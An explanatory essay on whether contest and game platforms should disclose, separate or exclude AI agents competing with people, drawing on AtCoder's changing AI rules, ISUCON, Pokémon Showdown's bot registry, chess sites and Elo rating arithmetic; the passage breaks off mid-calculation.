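# Should platforms disclose or separate AI agents that compete with people?

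## What it means to disclose or separate an AI competitor

People who enter programming contests, play online games, hunt for security flaws, bid for freelance work or trade shares now often compete against software. The platforms that run these competitions, and sometimes lawmakers, have to decide whether to tell people about the software and whether to have it compete separately. The problem is older than current AI. In late December 2016, an account named Master(P) began beating the world's best Go players in online games, including Ke Jie, then 19 and the world number one. The players knew their opponent only by its account name. It turned out to be an updated version of AlphaGo, the program from Google's London AI company DeepMind, according to Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players*. Telling Ke Jie before the game that his opponent was a program would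 have been disclosure, and ranking programs on their own list would have been separation.

### Agents, bots and the people behind them

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing its own actions, on behalf of a person or firm. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues on how agents may affect markets, distinguishes agents from other software with the example of an economist writing a paper. Google Scholar is not an agent, nor is an AI system that summarises papers the economist uploads, because each handles one request and the economist decides what to do next. Google's Deep Research is an agent because, once given an instruction, it searches the web, evaluates what it finds and assembles a report without anyone approving the steps in between.

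The operator is the person or firm that runs an AI agent and is responsible for it. Shahidi and colleagues use the word "principal" for roughly the same role, and apply it both to a shopper who uses an agent to buy something and to a platform that deploys its own agents. A platform that is also an operator writes the rules and keeps the records while running some of the competing agents.

"Bot" is a broader term than "AI agent" and covers any account or program that acts automatically, whether or not it uses modern AI. A script that presses "buy" at nine o'clock is a bot but not an AI agent, while AlphaGo was both. Statistics about bots can therefore include programs that are not AI agents. The analyst Ben Steenhuisen identified 24,779 bot accounts in ranked matches of the online game Dota 2 from mid-January 2026 onwards, and by his count 21.3% of all games in February included bots, according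 to Players' *Analyst discovers thousands of bots in ranked Dota 2 matches*. He grouped the accounts into networks by traits such as geography and style of play. Those traits could identify a simple script as easily as an AI agent, so his figures measure automation but not how much of it was AI.

Competitors also differ in how much of the work a human does. In an autonomous entry, an AI agent produces the moves, bids or other work with little or no human input. In an assisted entry, a human competes but uses AI for part of the task. An agent that negotiates a contract for its user is easy to distinguish from one that helps the user polish a résumé, but cases between these two are harder to classify.

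In the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a hacking contest run by the security-training company Hack The Box, teams break into practice systems and submit "flags", hidden strings of text that prove the break-in worked. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 54 teams had a total of 93 designated accounts for AI agents alongside their human members. If a team's agent finds a weakness, writes the attack and submits the flag while everyone else is asleep, that flag is autonomous work, but the team is still an assisted entry because people found its other flags. Classification is harder if the agent stalls halfway and a teammate types in one hint, or if a teammate uses a chatbot to solve the challenge and submits the flag from a personal account. These flags can't be classified by the account that submitted them, so the agent accounts'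 4.6% share of the contest's points is probably a poor guide to how much of the work AI did. Any rule that treats autonomous and assisted entries differently has to specify how much human input is "little", and some entries will be borderline wherever it sets the limit.

### Four policies

A platform has four basic options.

- Open entry: people and AI agents compete on the same terms, with no label.
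- Disclosure: someone (an opponent, the audience, the platform or a regulator) learns that a competitor is an AI agent.
- Separation: AI agents get their own division, rating, ranking, prize or venue. Some people call this segregation.
- Exclusion: AI agents may not compete at all.

Few platforms choose only one of these options. In the summer of 2026, a bot spent time in first place on one of the ordinary rankings of Pokémon Showdown, a site for online Pokémon battles, as the bot's pseudonymous developer announced in *Jaxcalibur* (2026). Smogon's *Initial policy on bots*, which the community behind the site's competitive play published in October 2026, combines three of the options. Operators must register their bots. Ordinary ranked play is to remain a contest between people, but anyone who wants to play against a bot may do so. AI help during a tournament brings an immediate ban. Hack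 The Box chose disclosure without separation. It labelled the agent accounts but counted their points towards the same ranking as everyone else's.

Rules that exclude AI can cover work people made with its help as well as work an AI agent made on its own. In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards took back two prizes, Game of the Year and Debut Game, from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* because its developer, Sandfall Interactive, had used generative AI while making it. The organisers had a "hard stance" against any use of generative AI, and according to Slashdot's *Do Gamers Hate AI?* the studio's representatives had agreed at submission that none had been used. The organisers therefore relied on the studio's word and learned of the AI use only after the voting.

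### Who may be told

A disclosure rule needs to specify who is told that a competitor is an AI agent. The opponent is the obvious candidate, because only the opponent can respond during the competition, by changing tactics or declining to play. The audience includes spectators, judges, and anyone who relies on the result later, such as an employer who reads a candidate's contest rating. A platform that knows which accounts belong to AI agents can pass the information on or leave those accounts out of its statistics. A regulator can use labels to reconstruct events after something has gone wrong, and on some trading venues only regulators see them.

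A platform may know that a competitor is an AI when the other players do not. From August to October 2022, the technology company Meta entered Cicero, an AI agent for the negotiation game Diplomacy, in an online league on the site webDiplomacy. Cicero played 40 games against 82 anonymous human competitors and sent the six other players an average of 130 messages per game. The site notified users that it took part in AI research and that some of its game modes allowed play against AI agents. But nobody told the people in those 40 games that one of the seven players was a program, because Meta wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human and a label would have ruined the test. The platform knew about Cicero, but its general notice didn't help players who were deciding whether to trust a particular ally's promise and needed to know whether that ally was an AI.

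The timing of disclosure matters for the same reason. The Go world learned who Master(P) was only after the games were over. The audience could still use this to make sense of the results, but it came too late for Ke Jie, who had already played.

### What may be split

Separation also needs a precise definition, because a platform can give AI agents and people separate matches, ratings, rankings, prizes or entire venues. People sometimes argue about "separate leagues" without saying which of these they mean.

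If a platform splits matches, people never meet an AI agent unless they ask to. If it splits only the rankings, the published list leaves AI agents out, or gives them a list of their own, while the games carry on as before. The choice makes a real difference to ratings, the scores from which many platforms work out their rankings. Under the Elo system, familiar from chess, a player with rating A who meets an opponent with rating B has an expected score of

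E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)),

and a loss lowers the player's rating by K × E, where K is a constant that the platform sets. Let K be 32. A player on 2,000 who loses to a strong bot with a settled rating of 2,500 gives up fewer than 2 points. If the same bot has just opened a new account and has climbed only as far as 1,500, the loss costs about 30. Removing the bot from the published ranking afterwards does not give those points back. A platform that wants people's ratings to reflect play among people has to split the matches too, or at least stop counting the mixed ones.

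A platform can separate only the prizes, so that an AI agent can top the rankings while the money goes to the highest-placed human. Giving agents and people different venues is the most thorough separation. Shahidi and colleagues expect that websites may eventually offer parallel access, with fast, data-rich interfaces for agents alongside ordinary pages for people. Other platforms, such as the Japanese programming-contest site AtCoder, keep a single venue and split competitors into divisions.

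Platforms can disclose or separate AI competitors and still compare them with people. At an event in November 2025, Hack The Box set AI-augmented teams and human-only teams the same challenges. Pogorelec reports that the AI-augmented teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate overall, and at 1.69 times the human rate among the top 5% of teams. The team that finished all 36 challenges was human-only, while the best AI-augmented team finished 32. AI agents have improved a good deal since then, but the design still works. The organiser could measure a gap that a single unlabelled ranking would have hidden, because it knew which teams used AI.

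A platform must know which competitors are AI agents before it can separate or exclude them. Separation therefore always includes disclosure to the platform, and usually to the public as well, since anyone can see who is in a separate AI division.

### What the competition is for

Which of these policies makes sense depends on what the competition is for. Five purposes cover most cases: enjoyment, measuring people, dividing a fixed prize, buying an output and setting a price. A policy that works well for one purpose can undermine another.

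Hidden bots are easiest to justify when the purpose of a match is enjoyment. PC Gamer's *Evidence mounts that Marvel Rivals stealthily places losing players in bot matches* describes evidence, gathered by players of the shooting game, that someone who loses twice in a row in the casual Quickplay mode will very probably be put in a match against six bots. The game's publisher, NetEase, has not confirmed this. If the players are right, a discouraged person gets an easy win and feels better, and labeling the bots would spoil that. Secretly giving players easy wins in ranked matches would make the ranks worthless, but by the players' account the bots stay out of the game's Competitive mode.

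Organisers of a competition that measures people need to know that people did the work. An employer may value a high contest rating as a sign of what a candidate can do, and opening entry to AI agents destroys that value even if it makes every match more exciting to watch. Awards for craft have the same problem. *AI kills another coding competition* (Chalk, 2026) reports that the Atari Homebrew Awards, which honoured hobbyists' new games for old Atari consoles, closed after eight years because the organiser had no interest in "giving awards to the output of large language models". Jaxcalibur's developer withheld the bot's code and trained model out of concern that someone with a copy could climb the rankings or even win tournaments in a way that is hard to detect.

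Disclosure does not help much when competitors divide a fixed prize. If a contest pays its top ten finishers and AI agents take six of the places, six people miss out on money they would otherwise have won, and labeling the agents does not change that. Splitting the prize into separate pools for people and agents would help. A job vacancy is also a fixed prize, and Shahidi and colleagues point out that when AI lets people tailor applications for almost no time or money, employers receive too many and find it harder to pick the right candidate. Applicants as a group may end up no better off, even though each acts sensibly.

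A buyer who is paying for an output has a reason to let AI agents compete. A company that pays for reports of security flaws wants the flaws found, and if it bars AI agents to protect the income of human hunters, it may leave open a flaw that an attacker's AI agent will find. But the buyer still has to read the submissions, and when they are easy to produce, checking them can take more effort than they are worth. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond with fees or limits on posting. For some buyers, human authorship is also part of the output. Someone who wants a wedding speech written by a person can't tell whether they got one unless sellers disclose AI agents.

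Anonymity can be legitimate in a market that sets a price. Disney bought the land for Walt Disney World without revealing that it was the buyer, because landowners who knew would have asked for more. A rule requiring every bidder's AI agent to identify itself as AI to the other side could expose buyers to a milder form of the same problem. The label "AI agent" reveals much less than Disney's name would have, but a seller could still learn something useful from it, such as that the bidder is in no hurry and is probably haggling with many other sellers at once. In a contest meant to measure people, however, the same anonymity, which Master(P) had, would defeat the purpose.

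Many competitions serve several of these purposes at once for different people. Most visitors to Pokémon Showdown want an enjoyable game against another person, while those near the top of the rankings want to know how good they are. Smogon also uses ranked play to compile usage statistics and to decide who can vote on which Pokémon to ban. An unregistered bot could give someone a good practice game while also distorting the statistics and earning its operator a vote.

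## Programming contests: AtCoder's rules from 2024 to 2026

AtCoder has rewritten its rules on AI at least six times since June 2024 and has published its reasons each time. The site runs two kinds of contest. In an algorithm contest, entrants write programs that must find exact answers to several mathematical problems. The Beginner Contest uses the most familiar types of problem, the Regular Contest is harder, and the Grand Contest requires the most original thinking. In a heuristic contest, everyone works on a single problem, such as planning a factory's production. Nobody knows the best answer, and the highest score wins. Short heuristic contests last less than a day, and long ones can last two weeks.

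AtCoder's rules refer to "generative AI", which includes chatbots and code-completion tools as well as AI agents. Most of the rules therefore deal with people who use AI to help with their entries, and only a few clauses concern AI that competes on its own.

### Algorithm contests: from a single limit to a near-total ban

The June 2024 rule applied only to the Beginner Contest, where AI could already solve about half the problems. AtCoder barred entrants from pasting a problem's text or image into an AI system, but they could describe the problem to a chatbot in their own words and use its output. This distinction is odd, since a good paraphrase gives the AI nearly all the information in the original. AtCoder wanted entrants to be able to tell easily whether they were breaking the rule. According to its *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC Due to the Rise of Generative AI* (2024), the only alternative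 was to ban particular software completely.

AtCoder was mainly concerned with whether its ratings reflected participants' own ability. Someone who submits a chatbot's answer shows nothing about their skill as an engineer, and AtCoder thought such submissions had already made its ratings somewhat less reliable. It admitted that detecting cheats was "often impossible" and said it relied on participants' conscience, as it already did for secret collaboration online.

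AtCoder did not change the rules for its Regular and Grand Contests. AI rarely solved their problems, and AtCoder promised not to select any that AI could solve by itself. It also saw some value in people competing with AI's help. For example, an entrant might have a chatbot write a slow brute-force program and use it to check their own faster one.

In November 2024 AtCoder tightened its limits on AI and extended them to the Regular Contest. Entrants could now use AI to complete code faster, but not to solve any part of a problem or to get ideas. In *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC* (2024), the company reported "considerable dissatisfaction among users" and much less enjoyment of the contests. It judged AI's overall effect on ratings to be insignificant, so ratings weren't the reason this time. Codeforces, another large contest site, restricted AI tools at about the same time. A banner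 about its new rule appears above a contest announcement that atcoder_official (2024) posted there in October.

For the Grand Contest, AtCoder still relied on picking problems that AI couldn't solve. This failed on 28 September 2025, when an AI solved the 1,400-point problem C of Grand Contest 073. The contest's administrator, maroonrk, apologised the same day in *AtCoder Grand Contest 073 Announcement* (2025). As far as maroonrk knew, only paid AI plans could solve the problem, so entrants who paid for one could gain points that users of free services could not.

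Before the contest, maroonrk tested the problems on OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro until the account reached its query limit, and the model failed. Only two of those attempts used the final wording of problem C, but maroonrk doubted that this was the root cause and blamed overconfidence. Such testing can also miss problems that AI can solve, because an organiser can make only so many attempts, while every entrant gets a fresh one and some have better tools. The contest still counted towards ratings because the rules had allowed AI, and maroonrk thought that cancelling the ratings would amount to applying a new rule retroactively. To dilute the contest's effect on ratings, maroonrk promised to hold more Grand Contests and to ban AI from them.

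Within a week, AtCoder banned generative AI in all three algorithm contests. The rules, dated 3 October 2025, let entrants use it only to translate the problem statement, with AtCoder's exact prompt. AtCoder also stopped allowing AI code completion. According to its *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* (2025), it couldn't draw a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable completions, and a tool might suggest something far cleverer than the coder had wanted. Entrants must also avoid reading the AI summaries above search results. However, the full rules allow them to bring code that AI wrote before the contest (AtCoder, 2025), so a well-prepared entrant can still benefit from AI.

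### Heuristic contests and the AI agents that won them

AtCoder at first allowed more use of AI in heuristic contests. Under the rules of June 2025, entrants could ask a chatbot to suggest strategies, write code from a description and fix bugs. The company banned only automated improvement loops, in which software generates many candidate solutions, scores them and keeps the best. AtCoder (2025) gave the example of a script that sends the same prompt 100 times and compares the outputs. Entrants could use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code as long as the agent didn't run test cases and choose between candidates by itself. AtCoder worried that automated loops would make the contests "pay-to-win", and it wanted human creativity and trial and error to remain central.

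The rule was preventive, according to AtCoder's *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* (2025), and most earlier uses of AI would not have broken it. AtCoder cited unnamed recent research, and may well have had ALE-Agent in mind. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that had worked with AtCoder on a benchmark, built ALE-Agent specifically for heuristic contests. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the agent finished 21st among more than 1,000 people in a live contest in May 2025.

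ALE-Agent continued to compete after the ban by special permission, and on 14 December 2025 it won Heuristic Contest 058, beating 804 people. Entrants had four hours to plan production with machines that make apples and machines that make those machines. Sakana AI puts the cost at about $1,300, most of it for 4,773 calls to models from OpenAI and Google, an average of about 20 a minute. The agent generated several programs at once, summarised what had worked and used those lessons in the next round. AtCoder had forbidden other entrants to use this method.

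Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected AI to do badly because he thought a good solution required insight from experiments. After reading the agent's logs, he still thought people had done better on the part that needed this insight, but the agent had tried a vast number of variations and found an optimisation method he hadn't anticipated. The win was exceptional for the agent, whose calculated rating across contests was 2592, equivalent to 66th place among active users.

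ALE-Agent competed in the ordinary standings under the account name "fishylene". AtCoder knew that the account belonged to an AI agent, but a rival could not have known this from the name alone.

OpenAI's agents competed under a more open arrangement, the exhibition match. Each year AtCoder invites top competitors to Tokyo for its World Tour Finals. Before the 2025 heuristic final, AtCoder (2025) announced a "Humans vs AI" match, with OpenAI as a sponsor, so finalists and viewers knew about the AI in advance. AtCoder posted the standings that included OpenAI's entry on a separate exhibition page.

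The prizes were also separate, at least in 2026. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) lists 1,000,000 yen for first place and an extra 600,000 yen, the Humanity Prevails Award, for a participant who "defeats the AI and achieves first place". If the AI counted in the main ranking, anyone in first place would already have beaten it, and the award would not need to mention defeating it. So a person could apparently win the first prize while losing to the AI. AtCoder disclosed the AI to everyone and separated rankings and prizes, but kept a shared match because the comparison between people and the AI was the attraction.

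In 2025, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, won the ten-hour heuristic final. OpenAI's system led for most of the contest but finished second, and Dębiak's score was about 9.5% higher. OpenAI's models weren't yet good enough to enter the algorithm final, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

In July 2026, OpenAI won both finals. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem meant to favour people, but Dębiak said that OpenAI "completely demolished" the human finalists. He guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. In the seven-hour algorithm final, the system solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder,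 a top competitive programming contest* (2026) gives the scores as 8,300 points for the AI and 4,300 for the best human.

The system took about three hours to solve problem D, which at least one person also solved. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that six months earlier the system couldn't have solved most of the problems. At the ceremony, the organisers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards.

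### The August 2026 ban in short contests

AtCoder said it changed the heuristic rules because ordinary chat services had begun to run improvement loops by themselves. It didn't cite OpenAI's victories, which affected far fewer entrants. Given only a standard prompt, some of these services would write code, test it and improve it repeatedly, according to AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026). An entrant could therefore break the June 2025 rule without meaning to, or even knowing. Since 2024, AtCoder had wanted rules that people could easily tell they were following, and this one no longer met that aim.

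The new rule, which prohibits generative AI in short contests, took effect on 29 August 2026 with Heuristic Contest 070. AI could now do most of the work from the problem statement alone, and AtCoder wanted results to depend on entrants' own reasoning and experiments. It was also concerned that expensive AI plans could give some entrants an advantage.

Entrants may still translate the problem statement, and convert the tools that come with the contest into another programming language, using prompts that AtCoder specifies. They may also use approved code-completion features from GitHub Copilot, Cursor and JetBrains. The rule for algorithm contests is stricter. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) attributes the difference to the greater length of heuristic solutions and to the fact that a completion tool that responds instantly doesn't spend time working out an approach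 to the problem. AtCoder limits this judgement to "at present", which is sensible because it once allowed completion in algorithm contests too.

### Two divisions for long contests

A ban is harder to impose on a two-week contest. Solutions are even longer, and many entrants write code with AI every day, so AtCoder feared that a complete ban would keep those entrants away. It first planned to allow standard chat services, including those that test the code they write, because users can't easily find out what such services do internally. On 30 July 2026 it dropped that plan and began consulting its users about having two divisions instead.

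Under the proposal in AtCoder's survey, *長期AHCの参加部門に関するアンケート* (2026), entrants in the human-only division would not be allowed to use generative AI to think of approaches, to write, review or debug code, or to analyse their scores. Code completion and translation would be among the few exceptions, and entrants could still use AI at work or for anything else unrelated to the contest. Entrants in the with-AI division could use generally available AI services for all the tasks barred in the human-only division.

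Both divisions would get the same problem and appear on one standings page, with each competitor's division marked beside their name. Each division would have its own ratings, based only on results within it. Readers could see how far ahead AI users were without those users lowering the ratings of people who worked alone. Separate pages would protect the ratings equally well but make the divisions harder to compare.

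AtCoder's plan would separate human competitors into two divisions, one of them with AI, and exclude most autonomous entries from both. AtCoder regards the heuristic contest as one in which people solve problems, "not a contest of AI system development", so it would bar purpose-built agents such as ALE-Agent and systems that use scripts to automate the cycle of writing, running and improving code.

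That distinction may not last long. An entrant who gives a commercial chat service the problem statement and leaves it running does little more during the contest than the builder of a dedicated agent does, and perhaps much less overall once the work of building the agent is counted. AtCoder has not decided whether to allow services that run improvement loops internally. It said it would decide in light of the survey, later contests and progress in AI.

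AtCoder would not divide short contests. Problems designed for people with AI would be too hard for people without it, while conventional problems already leave users of expensive AI plans little to contribute. For in-person contests, including the World Tour Finals, where organisers can see the competitors, it is considering either a human-only format or one that permits AI under much stricter limits than online. LakeCTF, a hacking contest at the Swiss university EPFL, banned large language models from its ten-team in-person final in 2026, according to EPFL (2026).

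The two divisions do not appear to have started. In August 2026 AtCoder said it first had to change its contest system and would announce the timing separately. It does not seem to have announced the timing by early December.

AtCoder doesn't expect bans on AI to last. It thinks writing large amounts of code without AI will become rarer, and it doesn't want to remove permitted features every time AI improves. Once AI is cheap enough, AtCoder may offer an official AI service, give every entrant the same fixed amount of credit and forbid all other AI during contests. It is considering this for both short and long heuristic contests.

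Such a system would make using AI well part of the skill that a contest measures, and a larger budget would no longer buy a better model or more attempts. Entrants would have to decide which questions were worth spending credit on. They could still secretly consult a second AI on another computer, and they would gain more by doing so if outside models were much stronger than the official one.

### ISUCON: no limits, and a bigger problem

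ISUCON, another Japanese programming contest, places no limits on AI. Teams get eight hours to make a slow web service run as fast as possible, and an automatic benchmark scores the result. The previous edition, in December 2024, did not restrict AI either, but it predated the main coding agents. For 2026 the organisers kept AI unrestricted and made the problem larger to match, according to *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評* by whywaita (2026), one of the problem's designers. Teams received a photo-sharing service that had users in three regions and already ran on five servers with different roles. In earlier years the designers had left out some complications because they feared no team would get through them in eight hours.

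An autonomous AI agent produced the winning score. Its operator, a former chief technology officer known as kawasy, had spent more than three months building and testing the software around Claude Code, then let it run continuously for the full eight hours, according to *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい* (laiso, 2026). Other teams also used Claude Code and similar tools heavily.

The runner-up also relied on Claude Code, and went from a first measured score of 3,628 points to 475,546. In *ISUCON2026 準優勝 参加記*, ichyo (2026) recalls mostly watching Claude Code work and occasionally asking a question. Some of the questions helped. For example, asking why one server was idle led to a further improvement.

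Delegating everything didn't guarantee a place near the top. A student team also planned for its human members not to read or write code. It scored 211,213 points, less than half the runner-up's total, and finished 36th overall and second among students (pirosiki, 2026, *ISUCON2026に参加して学生2位でした*). The teams had access to similar tools, so a good deal of the gap presumably came from preparation and decisions people made on the day.

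laiso argues that the winner's preparation mattered more than the eight hours of autonomous running. It included practising on past problems, writing new ones and designing ways to evaluate the agent, and laiso suspects that this alone was expensive. People at ISUCON were still competing with each other, but to a large extent they were competing to build the best agent, which is the kind of contest AtCoder has said it doesn't want to run. For a contest about making web services faster this may be a fair reflection of how engineers now work. It would suit AtCoder's ratings, which are meant to measure people, much less.

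### Contests that closed

Two game-making competitions stopped after their organizers found no workable rule on AI. James, who runs the Atari Homebrew Awards, suspended the awards on 23 November 2026, after some developers had been releasing several games a week using AI. He hopes to resume them in later years. Rétrologie's *Atari Homebrew Awards suspendus face aux jeux faits par IA* (2026) describes the three rules he considered.

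Banning all use of AI would have ruled out talented programmers who had used it only for a repetitive chore such as data entry. Allowing all of it would have pitted games that AI made in a few days against games that people had coded by hand over months. A limit in between would have required James to know how much of each game AI had made. There is no standard way to calculate that, many developers didn't disclose it, and some wouldn't answer even when he asked repeatedly.

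The format of the awards made this worse. Developers didn't submit games. James considered every game released during the year, so he had no entry form on which to require a declaration, and developers never agreed to any rules. Gach (2026) points out in *Atari Homebrew Awards Canceled Over Torrent Of AI Games* that software that claims to detect AI can produce false accusations, so it was no substitute. A separate category for AI-made games would have had the same problem.

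The Australian STEM Videogame Challenge did have a disclosure rule. Since 2014 it had invited school students to make a game on a set theme, alone or in teams of up to four. They could use AI to generate some of the code and to find and fix bugs if they described this in the design document submitted with the game, according to 稲川 (2026), in *学生がAIだけでゲームを制作し提出。12年続いた海外のゲーム開発コンテスト、審査困難により終了へ*. A Reddit user who claimed to have been a judge wrote that some students still submitted games made entirely with AI. Judges struggled to tell which games these were, and didn't feel they could give them zero.

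The same user suspected that funding was also a factor, but the organiser, ACER, attributed the closure to AI. *Student Game Development Competition Shut Down Because Kids Kept Submitting AI Slop* (Parrish, 2026) quotes Cathy Zemaitis of ACER as saying it had become "harder to judge what students made themselves". Some commenters objected that the students had only used the tools of the industry they hoped to join. That would be a good argument for a contest that rewards the best game, but this one existed so that students would learn by making one. A parent wrote that the competition had given their teenage son and his friends a shared project for several years, and that the son was "visibly gutted" to hear it was over.

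AtCoder also couldn't be sure who had done the work, but it kept running contests. This was easier for AtCoder because its short contests last hours, so an honest entrant can fairly easily follow a rule of "no AI until the contest ends", whereas a game takes weeks or months to make and may involve AI in dozens of small ways. AtCoder's software also scores the entries, so a large number of AI-made submissions adds no judging time. ACER could have turned its challenge into a contest in making games with AI, but it told PC Gamer that it had no plans to do so or to replace the event.

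## Online games: registered bots on Pokémon Showdown and hidden bots at poker tables

Online game sites pair strangers, and a bot can join as easily as a person. Pokémon Showdown, chess sites and poker rooms handle bots differently, partly because their players have different things to lose.

### A registry instead of a ban

Jaxcalibur, the bot that reached first place on one of Showdown's rankings in August 2026, was much stronger than earlier Pokémon bots. It learned by playing millions of games against itself, and it simulates thousands of possibilities every turn. According to *Jaxcalibur*, the bot held first place about 20% of the time over three weeks, with a peak rating of 2557. The strongest previous bot its developer knew of, FoulPlay, had peaked at around 2341, roughly good enough for the top 50. One human player, MichaelderBeste2, did better than Jaxcalibur, holding first place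 about half the time. Jaxcalibur plays only random battles, in which the site gives each player a random team, and it can't build its own team.

On 28 August the developer stopped entering the bot in ranked games and let its rating decay. Anyone could still challenge it. Six weeks later, Smogon announced that it wanted much the same arrangement for every bot.

Smogon considers bots inevitable because it can't control what people build and building a bot has become much easier. It would rather work with developers than risk "forcing them underground", and it invites them to help solve the problems their bots cause. Once its registry opens, running an undeclared bot will be a bannable offence. Smogon expects the policy to change with technology and opinion, and admits that the announcement alone won't solve anything immediately.

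Showdown's staff had already judged a complete ban impossible. When several players called for one in an earlier forum debate, *Ladder Bots and Usage-Based Tiering*, a senior organiser cited this judgment and told them to stop. A registry won't make cheaters' bots easier to find, because cheaters won't register. It mainly helps with hobbyists like Jaxcalibur's developer, who publish their results and want human opponents to test against. A complete ban would force them to stop or hide, but a registry gives them a reason to stay in the open, where staff can learn from them what current bots can do.

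Smogon allows optional games against bots because people can learn from them. But many people come to Showdown because they enjoy playing other people online in the official Pokémon games, and Smogon wants to preserve that experience "in as pure form as possible".

The policy covers assisted play less completely. Smogon doesn't want bot-assisted play to become the norm online, and it treats AI help in a tournament as "ghosting", its existing offence of getting outside help during a match. But a registry of bots won't list a person who uses a bot's suggestions in ordinary ranked games, even though their opponents face much the same play as they would against the bot itself.

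### Statistics and votes

Smogon also wants to use the registry to keep bots out of ordinary ranked play, usage statistics and votes on the rules. Smogon uses the statistics to sort Pokémon into tiers. If enough people use a Pokémon in the main tier, OverUsed, players in the tiers below can no longer use it. A bot that plays the same team in thousands of games could therefore make a Pokémon unavailable in those lower tiers.

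In the earlier debate, players feared that bots had done this to Excadrill, a Pokémon popular in the tier below. The senior organiser proposed letting tier leaders veto a change if they had evidence that bots had caused it, and logging every veto publicly. Another participant suggested counting only games from accounts linked to registered Smogon members. The organiser rejected using only tournament games because they made up less than 2% of the data, and considered deliberate manipulation of so small a sample a far bigger threat than the bots. The staff delayed that round of changes to check for manipulation, then concluded that all the changes were valid and promised a technical solution. The fear about Excadrill may have been unfounded, or at least the bots made too little difference to change the result.

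Once operators register their bots, the platform should be able to leave the bots' teams out of its statistics easily. The bots would still have an indirect effect because, as one player pointed out, people who keep meeting bots start choosing teams that beat them, and those choices are counted as human play. Keeping bots out of ranked matches would solve this, at least for the registered ones.

Another complaint in the thread was about bots that climbed the rankings by taking as long as possible over every turn until their opponents quit. Smogon could forbid deliberate stalling and punish any account that does it, without needing to know which accounts are bots.

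Votes are a harder problem, because Smogon uses ranked results as evidence of a voter's knowledge. When it holds a "suspect test", a vote on whether to ban some element of the game, players earn a vote by doing well on a new account. In September 2026 it held one on Stealth Rock, a move that damages Pokémon as they enter the battle. Smogon's *Gen 4 Random Battle Suspect Process* required voters to reach, without outside help, a rating of 1650 and an estimated 85% chance of beating a typical opponent. On that second measure, FoulPlay peaked at 88% and Jaxcalibur at 95.3%. Neither figure comes from the format used in the Stealth Rock vote, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that bots can comfortably meet this kind of requirement.

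The requirement is supposed to show that voters understand what they are voting on and care enough about the result to spend time on it. Both are principles in *Reintroducing COIL*, a proposal on how players should qualify to vote. Someone who qualifies by leaving a bot running overnight shows neither. A few such votes could also change a result. In April 2026, Smogon banned another move, Tera Blast, with 61% of the vote, just above the 60% it normally requires.

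Smogon seems to have implemented little of this so far. The registry doesn't appear to have opened by early December. Smogon has continued to hold votes, including one that began at the end of October on whether to allow the Pokémon Roaring Moon. It published its November usage statistics as usual on 1 December and does not seem to have announced that they exclude bots. For now, Smogon relies mostly on older rules against outside help and on operators who choose to behave as Jaxcalibur's did.

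### Marked accounts for chess engines

Chess sites have had longer to work on this. Free chess engines, programs that calculate the best move, have been far stronger than any human for many years, and anyone can run one on a phone, so a bot could clearly reach the top of a chess site's rankings.

The free chess site Lichess gives bots a separate type of account. It lists these accounts publicly and puts a BOT tag beside their names, so people can see when they are playing a bot. Lichess' *Fair play* allows people to use a chess engine only in games against the site's own AI, and forbids it in all other games, including those against BOT accounts.

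When Lichess launched bot accounts, it gave them no tournaments, leaderboards or trophies, because a contest between bots would come down to "who's got the biggest CPU to run Stockfish on". Stockfish is the best-known free chess engine. Lichess could have made such a contest fair by running all the engines on its own computers, but it didn't want to. AtCoder had a similar worry about people who could pay for more AI. Operators who only want to test a program against people have a good reason to accept the bot tag, because they risk a ban if they run the program from an ordinary account.

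The tag tells opponents that they are playing a bot, but it doesn't protect ratings if games against bots count towards them. One Lichess bot played completely random moves, and people could easily exploit it because they knew this. Some beat it repeatedly to raise their ratings, and others lost to it on purpose to lower theirs, until the bot could no longer play rated games.

In *computer assisted accounts*, a Lichess user proposed a third type of account for people who want to play with an engine's help and with their opponents' knowledge. This would give honest experimenters somewhere to play, but it would do little about cheats who enjoy beating people who think the game is fair, since a label would spoil their enjoyment.

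Chess.com, the largest chess site, runs its own bots and lets people use engines against them. In games between users, its *Fair Play Policy* (2024) requires players to choose all their own moves, and bans engines, bots, browser extensions and any other tool that analyses a position during play. As on Lichess, players may use opening books in slow games. Chess.com sometimes makes exceptions for people who make chess videos, but only in unrated games or on specially authorised accounts. Unlike Lichess, it has no general exception for outside developers' bots.

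If Chess.com closes an account for cheating, it may say so publicly on the account, so past opponents can find out after their games are over. Its code of conduct, *Community Policy* (2026), also lists "separated playing pools" among the penalties for misbehaviour. Chess.com can therefore keep some accounts apart from other players, and it does this to penalise people who misbehave.

Enforcing the rules is a large job. According to *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*, the site analysed about 20 million games a day in the first three months of 2025 and closed about 314,000 accounts, or roughly 105,000 a month. It closed 152,000 in January 2026 and 130,000 in February. The increase may be due to more cheating, better detection or more players. The totals include offences such as fixing results, so they are not a count of bots.

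### How a hidden bot distorts ratings

A hidden bot does the most damage to other people's ratings when its account is new, because the site doesn't yet know how strong it is. Suppose a bot with a true strength of 2400 opens an ordinary account, starts at 1500 and meets a person who is rated 1500 and plays at that level. The Elo formula for the expected score uses only the difference between the two players' ratings. Both accounts show 1500, so the system expects the person to score

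1 / (1 + 10^0) = 0.50.

But the person is really facing a player of strength 2400, and will score on average

1 / (1 + 10^((2400 − 1500)/400)) = 1 / (1 + 10^2.25) ≈ 0.006.

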